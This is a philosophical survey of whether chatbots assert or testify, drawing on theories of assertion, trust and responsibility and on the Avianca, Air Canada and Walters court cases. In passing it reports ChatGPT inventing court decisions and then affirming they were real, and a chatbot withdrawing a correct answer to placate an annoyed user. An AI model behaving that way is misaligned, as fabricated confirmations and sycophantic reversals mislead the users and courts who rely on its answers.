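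Understanding a sentence isn't enough to assert it. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone understands the sentence but doesn't assert it. The speaker apparently also has to intend to say something and be able to believe or disbelieve it. (She needn't believe it, since liars make assertions.) Bernard Williams applied this point to machines in 1973. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) explains that he noted that a person can state the opposite of what she believes without anything having gone wrong in her. If a machine's output departs from the internal state that normally produces it, the machine has merely broken down. It cannot decide whether to be sincere, so Williams thought its "assertions" deserved heavy quotation marks.

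There is now some evidence about such internal states. Williams and Bayne cite experiments in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity in two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. Other researchers advise caution about such findings, and a state that resembles belief in some ways may not be belief. Still, the experiments make it hard to settle the question by reflecting on what the word "machine" means.

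The remaining objection in this group concerns the hearer's mind. On Paul Grice's account of 1957, a speaker who tells someone something has three intentions:

1. She intends to produce a belief in the hearer.
2. She intends the hearer to recognise that intention.
3. She intends the hearer to form the belief partly because of that recognition.

A librarian who leaves the library's history open on a visitor's desk, hoping that he will notice the date, has the first intention. She hasn't told him anything, because he could read the date without realising she wanted him to. A speaker can have all three intentions only if they can think about what other people think, and the studies available to Williams and Bayne in 2024 found that models did this unreliably. But toddlers are a problem for this account, as they were for Hinchman's similar analysis of telling. There is also evidence that adults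 often talk without such elaborate reasoning.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, agrees with the conclusion of these objections but thinks they miss the main issue. If assertion requires belief and intention, and chatbots produce only "quasi-assertions", a defender of chatbots can still insist that people learn from quasi-assertions just as they learn from assertions. Freiman and Miller illustrate this with a passenger who hears her gate announced over an airport loudspeaker. She seems to learn it in the same way whether an employee or a computer produced the announcement. Unless a sceptic can find a difference that affects how the hearer comes to know, or what she can demand of her source, the dispute is only about a word. The arguments from responsibility are attempts to find such a difference.

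### Sanctions and interests

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for being able to assert. The first is that an entity's outputs must have descriptive functions, meaning that they serve to report how things are. Much like Routledge, they think a pure text predictor fails this requirement, while a model fine-tuned for correctness or faithfulness to its sources may meet it. Because this is only one of the two requirements, they can grant that a model has a function related to truth and still deny that it asserts.

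The second requirement is that the people who deal with the entity must be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn regard assertion as a social practice governed by norms, and the sanction they have in mind is mainly a loss of credibility. It has three conditions:

- The audience keeps track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

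A librarian who keeps giving visitors wrong dates gets a reputation for it, notices that they have begun to check her answers, and is worse off as a result. Users and testers can keep track of a chatbot's record too. Some chatbots may also meet the second condition, since raters' judgements of their credibility shape their behaviour during fine-tuning. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that no current model meets the third condition, being worse off for a bad reputation. They write that such systems "do not have interests of their own" (quoted in Löhr, *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*), so nothing can be good or bad for them. They suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings.

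To show why the third condition matters, they imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, yet it seems implausible that it asserts anything or that pressing the button sanctions it. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has since used the comparison between models and thermometers in the debate over whether AI systems should have speech rights.

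The thermometer can't explain a reading, defend it against a challenge or withdraw it. Williams and Bayne point out that people expect all of this from someone who asserts, and that advanced chatbots do it fairly well. Our reluctance to call the thermometer a speaker might therefore be due to these gaps and not to its lack of interests. A woman who makes a statement on her deathbed has no credibility left to protect, but she clearly asserts it. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that she is still the kind of being that others can sanction, even if it is too late. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain why the relevant kind should be beings with interests rather than beings that respond to challenges.

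Companies are a harder case for Butlin and Viebahn. A drug company that prints "contains lactose" on a leaflet has asserted something. Regulators can fine the company and doctors can stop believing it, although it feels nothing. Butlin and Viebahn might say that these sanctions harm the company's staff and shareholders. But the firm that makes a chatbot also has staff and shareholders, who suffer if the chatbot becomes known for inventing dates. People would then be sanctioning the firm, and perhaps the firm would be making the assertion, with the model as its mouthpiece (a proxy assertion). Alternatively, they might say that a company has aims of its own, such as staying in business, which a loss of credibility frustrates. They would then be accepting that something can have interests without feelings, and would have to explain why the aims that training gives a model don't count. Williams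 and Bayne note that Butlin and Viebahn offer no general account of interests, so it is hard to tell how they would explain this.

One could also reply that training already penalises error, since fine-tuning makes a model less likely to repeat answers that raters mark down. If sanctions exist to keep speakers reliable, it shouldn't matter whether they hurt. The self-cleaning thermometer is meant to block this reply, because recalibration keeps it reliable too. Training also seems closer to an education than to a sanction. When a friend misleads you, you are the one who trusts her less, and she has to deal with you. Most of a model's training, by contrast, takes place before the user receives "1908", and that user's complaint may at best help to train a later version.

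Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give a more sweeping reply in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). They list several candidate rules for assertion, including a warrant rule ("assert *p* only if one has warrant to assert *p*"), and propose researching which of them a machine-learning system could follow. They expect that philosophers can strip the merely human features from their theories and arrive at a notion of assertion that fits machines. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever haven't produced the revised theory or shown that it would be better than the existing ones. Until somebody does, a sceptic can reasonably say that Cappelen and Dever are no longer talking about assertion.

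### Answering for a claim

If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, it makes no sense to blame the weapon, and the people who built and deployed it may have had too little control to deserve the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) use Robert Brandom's theory of assertion to argue that there is a similar gap in responsibility for claims.

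For Brandom, the meaning of a claim lies in what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who asserts that a pipe is made wholly of copper commits herself to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium. She also takes on a responsibility to defend the claim if anyone asks for reasons. Other people keep track of her commitments and whether she is entitled to them. The linguist David Schlangen (2025) adds that breaking a commitment must be able to have consequences, which can range from mild annoyance to prison. Some commitments concern actions. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire, with no idea that he ought to leave. Brandom concludes that the child can't really mean what he says.

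Sparrow and Flenady then argue as follows.

1. To assert is to undertake a commitment for which one is responsible to others.
2. Asserting is an action, and only a moral agent can be responsible for its actions.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So machines cannot assert, and their outputs are not testimony.
5. So a machine's output can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for it.

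They defend step 3 by arguing that we can hold something responsible only if we can conceive of it feeling remorse. We rely on faces, voices and bodies to tell remorse from mere irritation, and machines lack these. They admit that this reason is controversial, but the argument also works with any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents, and most people who write on the subject deny that they are.

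Sparrow and Flenady compare a model's output to the squawk of Brandom's parrot, which has learned to produce "That is red" whenever something red is in front of it. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell. But the parrot has not described anything or taken on a commitment that she could ask it to defend. They concede that ChatGPT can sometimes report that red things are coloured and not green, but they say it cannot stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to stop. Software that drives a car can stop at a red light, so the lasting difference must be responsibility, and that depends on step 2.

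Step 2 seems the weakest. Suppose a five-year-old runs in and says that her brother has fallen into the pond. Her parents rightly run outside. She can say how she knows, and if she has raised false alarms before, they will believe her less readily. She is answerable for her claim in these ways long before anyone would treat her as a full moral agent. Sparrow and Flenady could say that she already bears a little responsibility and is growing into the rest, whereas a model bears none and isn't growing into any. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes responsibility a matter of degree and allows a speaker with only some of it to testify. Companies again count against the point about faces, since people hold them responsible for false statements every day. Sparrow and Flenady would probably trace that responsibility back to particular people.

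Step 5 also needs care. Sparrow and Flenady write that machine "assertions" give us, in and of themselves, no reason for belief. But Brandom himself allows that the parrot's squawk is a reason to believe that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady can defend the narrower claim that the reason doesn't come from the machine's having vouched for anything. They also allow a person to vouch for a machine because it has proved reliable over time, even if that person can't explain how it works. A user who has checked a chatbot's dates for a hundred libraries could presumably rely on the next one on her own responsibility. She still seems to have a reason to believe the date, even though nobody else has to answer for it if it is wrong.

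Löhr argues that the company behind a chatbot often can't answer for what the chatbot says. He imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that keeps learning from its owner after she buys it. If it says the sun is shining when it isn't, it would be odd for her to resent Amazon, which sold her a learning device and does not control its particular sentences. Amazon is answerable for a defective product. But a friend who tells you something owes it to you in particular that her statement is true and that she has good grounds for it, and on Löhr's account nobody owes that to Alexa's owner. He concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots or deny that they speak, and he prefers the first option. His example relies heavily on the assistant still learning from its owner, and a company that advertises a finished chatbot as a source of facts has a weaker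 excuse.

Löhr also quotes van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker, who hold that ChatGPT could not assert anything even if its makers had designed it for truth, because it could not take responsibility for its output. If they are right, training a model to give more accurate answers cannot enable it to testify.

### Respect between speakers

Almotahari reaches the same conclusion by considering how people cooperate in conversation. He starts with Grice's idea that conversation is a joint activity in which each party makes the contribution that the shared purpose calls for. A cooperative speaker therefore needs what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to her partner's conversational goal and to act accordingly. For example, if you ask her when the library opened, your wish to know affects what she says. He uses this requirement in the following argument.

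1. Being a cooperative speaker requires discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to transmit knowledge as fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day models cannot make assertions.

Almotahari supports premise 2 by considering what users owe chatbots, rather than how the models work internally. He argues that discursive respect creates an obligation to return it, because someone who benefits from her partner's respect in a joint project and gives none back is free-riding. If you ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether she needs help, then walk away as she begins to explain, saying that you were only curious, you have treated her badly. But a user who closes the browser tab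 while a chatbot is mid-answer owes it neither an apology nor an explanation. Since she would owe the chatbot discursive respect if it had any for her, and she owes it none, Almotahari concludes that it has none. He suspects that the difference is a kind of vulnerability that chatbots lack, since a person can be made to feel small when others disregard her in conversation.

The judgement about the browser tab is surely right for present-day chatbots, but perhaps the user owes the chatbot nothing because it has no stake in the conversation that she could disregard. That doesn't show that it gives no weight to her stake. Almotahari defines discursive respect as a disposition to take someone's goal into account and act on it, and a system might have something like that disposition even if it can't be slighted. He replies that the attitude matters partly because it creates an obligation, so a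 state that creates none is not a close enough substitute. This reply makes premise 2 much safer but premise 5 harder to accept. It is not obvious why a hearer's knowledge should depend on whether she could hurt the speaker's feelings rather than on whether the speaker reliably gets things right for her.

Almotahari's best argument for premise 5 is that if you discovered a speaker was indifferent to your goal, you would lose the justification her word had given you. This is usually true, but probably because an indifferent person might have told you anything. Almotahari accepts that you could still learn from her if you had separate evidence that she was reliable.

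He also accepts that conversations with very young children don't follow Grice's model. Adults manage these conversations and don't expect the child to contribute equally, so a small child transmits knowledge in some other way and doesn't assert in his technical sense. He thinks that models may likewise transmit knowledge, as animals such as macaques do with reliable signals. His conclusion is therefore narrower than it sounds, because a father can learn from his three-year-old that the bath is overflowing whether or not her remark is the same kind of act as an adult's assertion.

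### A source that gives no assurance

A chatbot can print "I assure you that the library opened in 1911", but if nothing in it can take responsibility for the claim, the sentence doesn't give the kind of assurance that Hinchman and Moran describe. The user then has only evidence to go on, namely the output and whatever she knows about how often such outputs are right. A confident tone counts as evidence only to the extent that it has accompanied correct answers in the past.

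Álvarez and Espinosa reach a similar conclusion using Paul Faulkner's theory of trust. In Faulkner's predictive sense of trust, you depend on someone to do something and predict that she will. In his affective sense, you also expect your dependence to move her to do it. You can trust a speedometer only in the predictive sense. If it fails, you have no grievance against it, whereas a doctor who misses a common disease has let you down and may be liable. Álvarez and Espinosa think chatbots, like speedometers, can be trusted only in the predictive sense. They even reject the term "quasi-testimony", which Freiman and Miller use for machine outputs that resemble testimony and conform to similar norms, because they think the resemblance is superficial.

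Álvarez and Espinosa add that a user who relies on a chatbot soon runs out of justification. If asked how she knows that it is reliable, she may say that it has a good database, but she can't say how she knows that. Most people would run out just as quickly if asked about their doctor. Álvarez and Espinosa grant that the two cases can look alike, but reply that the doctor belongs to a community whose members hold one another to standards. This is an advantage, but people can benefit from it without being able to describe it, and outsiders can also test a chatbot.

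The most serious limit on the argument is that people learn from words that carry no assurance to them, as Evelyn, the eavesdropper, did. Similarly, a historian can learn from a private diary when a bridge closed, though the diarist gave nobody her word. A defender of the assurance view can reply that the diary is evidence for the historian, not testimony, and classify chatbot answers the same way. This preserves her claim about testimony but gives her no grounds for denying that users can gain knowledge from chatbots. They would gain it as people do from records or instruments, without the right to complain that someone broke their word.

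### When a person passes the text on

In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Their client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca over an injury that he said a serving cart had caused on a flight. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for legal research. He asked it whether one of the decisions was real, and it replied that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also invented.

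On the sceptics' view, ChatGPT asserted nothing to Schwartz. Schwartz told his colleague that the decisions supported their case, and LoDuca told the court so by signing. Neither had adequate grounds for his claim, and asking ChatGPT to confirm its own answer did not supply any. This matches Sparrow and Flenady's account of vouching, since the output became a claim that someone had to answer for when a person put it forward as his own. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum essay, says that such a person stakes some of his reputation, has to accept follow-up questions, and can't excuse a false claim by saying that it was only machine text. The essay recommends that people not share a model's text as though someone had written it.

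However, the fines do not prove that ChatGPT asserted nothing. If a human clerk had made up the decisions, the court could still have fined the lawyers who relied on her, and she would certainly have asserted falsehoods to them. The difference would have been inside the firm, where the lawyers could have demanded an explanation from the clerk and dismissed her.

Someone at home who asks a chatbot when a library opened gets the answer directly from the program, not through a lawyer. If the sceptics are right, nobody has asserted to her that the library opened in 1908. If she then tells a friend, "The library opened in 1908", she asserts it herself, and the friend may ask how she knows. She could instead say, "The chatbot gave 1908", which asserts only what appeared on her screen. She has excellent grounds for that, and her friend can decide how much to trust the chatbot's answer.

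## The view that models assert in a reduced or borrowed sense

Some philosophers are unhappy with both the claim that chatbots assert things and the claim that they assert nothing. Some propose that a chatbot's answer is an assertion by somebody else, such as the company that runs it. Others propose that the chatbot asserts only in the user's imagination, or only to some degree. These proposals differ on who should have had grounds for an answer such as "1908".

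### Reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously

Williams and Bayne give three reasons for not dismissing the idea that chatbots assert. The first is that chatbots are still around partly because their answers are informative often enough that people keep using them. Informing people therefore seems to be part of a chatbot's function, and on many theories an assertion aims at truth or presents something as true.

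A second reason is that chatbots seem to switch between kinds of speech. They ask questions, give warnings, play roles and quote other people. Users who complain about "hallucinations" rely on these differences. They object to a false date in an answer to a factual question but not in a short story they asked for, apparently because in the answer the chatbot has presented the date as a fact. A sceptic could reply that the difference comes from what the user asked for, but that doesn't explain why the chatbot's wording changes too.

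The third reason is that advanced chatbots, unlike the self-cleaning thermometer, can explain, defend and withdraw what they say. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, a paper mainly about chatbots' claims to have inner states, Petruzella (2025) observes that users, in turn, argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get frustrated when they are evasive, which nobody does with a thermometer. He is describing ordinary use, which readers can check against their own, not reporting a survey.

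Chatbots' habits of defending and withdrawing claims are better evidence that they make assertions than that those assertions are warranted. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of its invented court decisions was real, it stood by the decision, with no more grounds than it had for the original claim. A chatbot that withdraws a correct date merely because the user sounds annoyed isn't responding to evidence either. Williams and Bayne think this behaviour creates only a presumption that chatbots are speakers, which must then be weighed against objections about understanding, attitudes, other minds and sanctions. They find both sides weighty, so they look for a position that accommodates both.

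### The company as the real speaker

Philip Nickel argued in 2013 that the responsibility for a machine's speech lies with people or companies, or perhaps with nobody. He used the case of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. She does the talking, but the request is his and he answers for it. If a chatbot resembles the daughter, it makes proxy assertions, and the company behind it is the real speaker. The chatbot then needs no beliefs or interests of its own, and a norm of warrant applies to the company.

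But the father decided what his daughter should ask for, whereas nobody at the company decided on "1908" or knew that a user had asked about the library. A recorded "Please mind the gap" has an author, and so does a message from your brother that your phone reads aloud. Williams and Bayne think that a typical chatbot answer has no such author.

A defender can reply that people sometimes commit themselves to words they haven't foreseen. Someone who signs a blank cheque has to honour whatever sum another person writes on it. Green and Michel describe a police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever it issues. So lack of foresight doesn't seem to rule out commitment, provided the organisation has agreed to stand behind the output. Williams and Bayne answer that this reply covers only a few systems and leaves out the general-purpose chatbots that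 raised the question.

They add an objection from Butlin and Viebahn, who distinguish two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out a script for an absent colleague is only a conduit. A spokesperson who is free to choose her words makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can blame her if she gets it wrong. If chatbots are conduits, they are no different from talking clocks, and the proposal leaves out what made them seem like speakers. If they are spokespeople, they need the understanding and accountability that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary. The blank cheque may avoid this dilemma, because the signer alone is bound, whoever or whatever fills in the sum. But it helps only where a company has in effect signed something, and two legal cases show how hard that can be to establish.

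The first is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website after his grandmother died, and a chatbot there suggested he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Airline staff later told him this was not allowed. According to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that it was not liable for them. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that it made no difference whether information came from a static page or a chatbot.

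Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal had to find that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading representation through the chatbot, and that he relied on the representation and lost money as a result. So the tribunal treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own, although they contradicted the airline's policy. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that the airline's fault was failing to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The decision carries limited weight, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow lawyers that it was a low-level ruling that analysed the problem rather superficially.

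The second case had the opposite outcome. In May 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. The complaint had nothing to do with Walters, and he sued OpenAI for defamation. Brown and Hummel (2024) report that Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, refused to dismiss the case in January 2024. In May 2025 she gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. According to the ABA Journal, she found neither negligence nor actual malice on OpenAI's part.

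She also held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output to state "actual facts", as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains. ChatGPT had invented things for Riehl before and had repeatedly warned him that it could be wrong. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, adds that the lawsuit was more recent than ChatGPT's training data. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that Riehl established within 90 minutes that the summary was false.

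Walters had argued that warnings should not protect OpenAI. His brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who says she doesn't know whether a story is true and then tells it anyway. The comparison is good because a speaker can't always cancel an assertion by adding a disclaimer. If someone says "I'm often wrong about dates, but the library opened in 1908", she has still asserted that it opened in 1908, and we can ask how she knows. Williamson made a similar point about lotteries. Someone who flatly says "Your ticket did not win" is not excused by adding that she has no inside information.

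A standing warning also differs from a hedge on a particular claim. From a hedge such as "Probably around 1910, but I have no record of this library", the user can judge how far to trust that answer. A notice below the text box that ChatGPT may be inaccurate applies equally to a date it has looked up and a date it has guessed. The notice can still make a reader wary, and that was enough for the court, which was deciding what someone like Riehl could reasonably believe, not whether anybody had asserted anything. The case might have been harder if a less experienced reader had believed the summary.

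The proxy view helps reconcile the two decisions. Air Canada used its chatbot to answer questions about its own fares, on which it was the obvious authority, and its staff knew the correct answer. It therefore came close to asserting what the chatbot said. OpenAI told the Georgia court that its terms of use described ChatGPT as a tool for generating "draft language" and required users to take ultimate responsibility for anything they published. If we take those terms at face value, OpenAI declined to be the speaker, and nobody asserted anything about Walters to Riehl. But it is unclear whether a company can decline that role so easily while promoting its product as a source of information.

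Even when a company stands behind its chatbot, its grounds for the chatbot's answers are unusual. It can test the system and find that answers about fares or libraries are usually right. But those tests support every answer of that type equally, so the company can't use them to distinguish the "1911" that came from the library's history from the "1911" that was a guess. A norm that binds the company therefore becomes a rule about which systems to release and for what purposes. That rule is sensible and close to the one the tribunal applied, but a user can't use it to tell which of the two answers had grounds.

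### A make-believe speaker

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that the output of current chatbots is literally meaningless. On the main theories of meaning, words mean something because speakers have certain intentions, follow conventions, or stand in the right causal relations to things in the world, and he accepts that chatbots do none of these. But he thinks people who read the output as meaningful are playing a game of make-believe, in the philosopher Kendall Walton's sense, and are not confused.

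In Walton's theory, a prop is an object whose real features determine what the players should imagine. If a doll is in a cot, for example, children playing with it should imagine a baby in a cot. It doesn't matter who made the prop or why. If cracks in a rock spelled out a story about three bears, a passer-by could enjoy the story although nobody had written it. On Mallory's view, a chatbot's text is also a prop, and the speaker is a fictional character that users imagine when they read it.

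Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to parody a psychotherapist. It repeated people's statements and asked how they felt. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that the program had induced delusional thinking. Mallory replies that if she had thought the machine was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and understandably didn't want a colleague watching.

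Mallory argues that people can learn facts from a fiction because some games of make-believe are about the prop. If you hear that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is, because the coastline has roughly that shape. Similarly, a pocket calculator doesn't know arithmetic, but you can imagine that you ask it for a sum and it answers. You learn the sum because the marks on its display reliably correspond to correct results. People can play the same game with a Ouija board, but they learn nothing about the world from it because its messages have no such connection to the facts.

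The user interprets the output through the make-believe, and she can learn from it because the prop is reliable. She may imagine a helpful librarian who replies "1911" and really believe that the library opened in 1911. She could play the same game if the chatbot had guessed, so she needs some reason from outside the game to think that the answer depends on the facts. She may tell a friend that "the chatbot says it opened in 1911". Mallory thinks that such reports are literally false, since the chatbot has said nothing, but the friend can set aside the pretence and keep the date.

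On this account, a norm of warrant applies to the chatbot only within the game, where the imagined librarian may have spoken without grounds. Outside the game, it applies to the user who asserts the date. A company that advertises its chatbot as reliable would also need grounds for that claim.

Williams and Bayne object that Mallory understates the difference between a chatbot and a calculator. Mallory compares progress in chatbots to that in video games, whose characters have become more convincing since Pac-Man but no more real. Williams and Bayne think present models are closer to human speakers in substance and not just in appearance, and the evidence about belief-like states inside the models gives this view some support.

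It is also doubtful that everyone is pretending. Mallory accepts that someone who argues with a bot on Twitter, thinking it is human, is simply mistaken. A harder case is a user who knows she is dealing with a program, asks it for a date and believes the answer, without being aware of imagining anybody. Mallory could say that this user pretends as effortlessly as people do when they ask a calculator for a sum. But if pretence can be that effortless and unnoticed, it is hard to distinguish from just reading the output and relying on it.

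### Speech that is partly assertion

Williams and Bayne propose that advanced chatbots are proto-asserters, meaning that they have only some of the features of an asserter, or have them only in a limited form. They also call toddlers proto-asserters, because they think assertion develops gradually, as walking does. A one-year-old who takes a few unsteady steps isn't quite a walker, but it would be misleading to say that she can't walk. Similarly, a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" is doing something like what her older brother does when he says that he went to the zoo. Yet she may have only a hazy idea of what the word means and of what her listener knows, and she isn't concerned about her reputation for accuracy.

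The objections to chatbot assertion have less force against the claim that chatbots are proto-asserters. If a model only partly understands the word "red", or has states that only partly resemble beliefs, that counts against full assertion but is what one would expect of a proto-asserter. Williams and Bayne also cite work by Todd and colleagues, who found patterns of activity inside models that represent a task, such as naming the capital of a country. The researchers could start or interrupt the task by altering these patterns, so the patterns may play part of the role that intentions play in people. Williams and Bayne don't claim that chatbots resemble toddlers in general, since toddlers have feelings and bodies, and chatbots are much better at explaining and defending what they say.

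Green and Michel doubt that a speech act can come in degrees. They think one either asserts or doesn't, just as one either makes a bet or doesn't. Williams and Bayne seem to have the stronger argument here, because the abilities that assertion seems to require develop separately and gradually. Perhaps a child does make her first assertion at some particular moment, even if nobody can identify it, but a boundary that sharp would have to fall at a rather arbitrary point in her development.

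They don't specify which norm of assertion applies to a proto-asserter, though they say that we may assess chatbots against our norms. Their account of children suggests how this could work. If a toddler points at a picture of a rhinoceros and says "dino!", her father tells her that it isn't a dinosaur. He applies the ordinary standard of truth to what she said, but he doesn't accuse her of speaking irresponsibly. In the same way, a user could apply the norm to judge that "1908" lacked warrant, and an engineer could try to correct the system, without either blaming the chatbot. Any blame would fall on the adults involved.

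How fully something asserts is also a poor guide to how much warrant it has. The toddler who says "zoo!" has good grounds because she remembers being there this morning, even if she understands little about assertion. A chatbot may produce a fluent sentence about the library, offer reasons and apologise when corrected, without having any information about the library.

Marsili takes a related approach in his talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*. Williams and Bayne describe a capacity that develops by degrees, while he starts from the several conceptions philosophers have of assertoric force, which is whatever makes an utterance an assertion and not, say, a question. He argues that machine utterances satisfy these conceptions to different degrees, which would explain why people feel both that chatbots assert and that they don't. For instance, a chatbot's answer might do well if asserting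 means presenting something as true, but badly if it means taking responsibility for it. A critic who says that "1908" breached a norm of warrant would then have to say which conception she means. She might be able to fault the answer under the first, but she could hold the chatbot responsible only under the second.

### Theories made for human speakers

Cappelen and Dever suspect that current theories of assertion are "parochial" and "too anthropocentric", and they hope for one that fits machines. If they are right, chatbots might assert in the full sense, and the norm of assertion would apply to them directly. In reply, Williams and Bayne ask to see the better theory. They don't find the existing theories objectionably human-centred, and they doubt that the best theory will count present chatbots as full asserters.

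It seems best to consider the charge one requirement at a time. It is fair against Grice's requirement of layered intentions, which may be too demanding even for much of what human adults say. The requirement that a speaker can answer for her claim is harder to dismiss as a human peculiarity, because it gives the hearer someone to question and hold to account.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, makes a similar complaint about theories of testimony. He finds that they usually expect a testifier to have intentions, to be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and to be a possible object of trust. He agrees that machines fail on all three counts. Rather than stretch the old concept, he introduces a new one, AI-testimony, and defines when a person gains knowledge by it:

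1. The system produces an output that states a proposition, or from which someone can infer one.
2. An AI generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it with no other human directly involved.
3. The person experiences the output much as she would experience the same testimony from a human.
4. The proposition is true.

The second condition excludes a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction and a phone that reads out your brother's message. Helen, a virtual assistant, meets the condition. It used World Health Organization data to report that people had received 2,414,347,324 doses of COVID-19 vaccine by 21 June 2021, and no human had thought of that sentence or decided to send it. The third condition is a matter of degree, since a talking humanoid robot resembles a human informant more than a text window does.

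A machine that gives AI-testimony is not itself subject to any norm. Freiman assigns responsibility for the truth of its output to the people and institutions behind the system. He admits that this is a problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to say who should answer for it. He leaves the division of responsibility to later work.

The definition has a more serious fault if we care about warrant, because none of its conditions requires the system to have any grounds. A chatbot that guesses "1911" and happens to be right has stated a true proposition in a human-sounding way, without human involvement. According to the definition, the user now knows when the library opened, which can't be right. Freiman would probably add that the output must be reliable. Quasi-testimony, a notion he developed earlier with Boaz Miller, came closer to this because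 it included an epistemic norm. Weng Hong (2026) argues in *How is "AI testimony" possible?* that we can accept AI testimony without needing the category of quasi-testimony.

In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new definitions help much. Suppose a student has several chatbots each write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in the one she likes best. Her professor realises a chatbot wrote it but still learns something from it about Soviet media. The student's choice may count as direct human involvement, and Freiman's definition may then exclude an interesting case. Even with a flawless definition, we would still have to work out when to believe such outputs.

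Bell recommends treating the AI as if it were a human testifier for the purpose of answering a particular question, without claiming that it is one. He adapts an account of analogy in science by the philosopher Mary Hesse. We may carry a conclusion over from a human testifier to an AI if three conditions hold:

- The human and the AI share certain observable features.
- In the human case, those features cause or ground the property that interests us.
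- We know of no difference between the two that would break that connection.

A layperson choosing between two experts can compare their track records, look for signs of bias and ask whether other experts agree. These checks matter because they indicate which expert is more likely to be right, whether or not the experts have intentions. The same checks should therefore work for choosing between two AI systems.

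The method can also expose a bad analogy. Bell discusses Amber Ross's argument that people may defer to an AI whose workings they can't follow, as they defer to doctors. One condition for deferring to an expert is that the layperson hasn't done the expert's reasoning herself. A crude translation of this condition would permit deference to an AI whenever no person or transparent program has done the AI's task, even if anyone could easily do it. When a translation fails like this, Bell advises going back to the human case to find the feature the translation left out.

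On this approach, it is fairly clear that we can use a norm of warrant to evaluate a chatbot's answer without supposing that the norm binds the chatbot. A librarian who has no information about when the library opened has no grounds for answering "1908". The same is true of a chatbot with no such information, and its lack of feelings or intentions makes no difference. So we can judge that the chatbot's answer lacked grounds, but not that the chatbot should be embarrassed about it, because Bell lists vulnerability to the consequences of one's epistemic decisions among the human features that AI systems lack.

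Lackey's reasonable-belief norm is harder to apply to chatbots, because it also concerns why the speaker made the assertion. We can usually ask a human librarian what she based her answer on, and her reply is some evidence. For a chatbot, we need to know whether it gave its answer because of the information it had, which depends on how the system works inside. Bell accepts that his method is poorly suited to such questions, since this is where people and machines differ most. We can take the standard from the human case, but we have to examine the machine to find out whether it meets that standard.

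## The view that a model is an instrument rather than a testifier

Some philosophers think that people should treat chatbots as instruments, much as a nurse treats a thermometer. When she reads 39.2 degrees, she asks whether the thermometer works and whether she placed it properly. Similarly, if a user reads in a chatbot's output that a library opened in 1908, the warrant for her belief depends on whether she was right to rely on the chatbot for this sort of fact. On this view, it doesn't matter whether anybody asserted it. The view suits sceptics about chatbot assertion because they still have to explain how people learn things from chatbots.

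### Clocks and speakers

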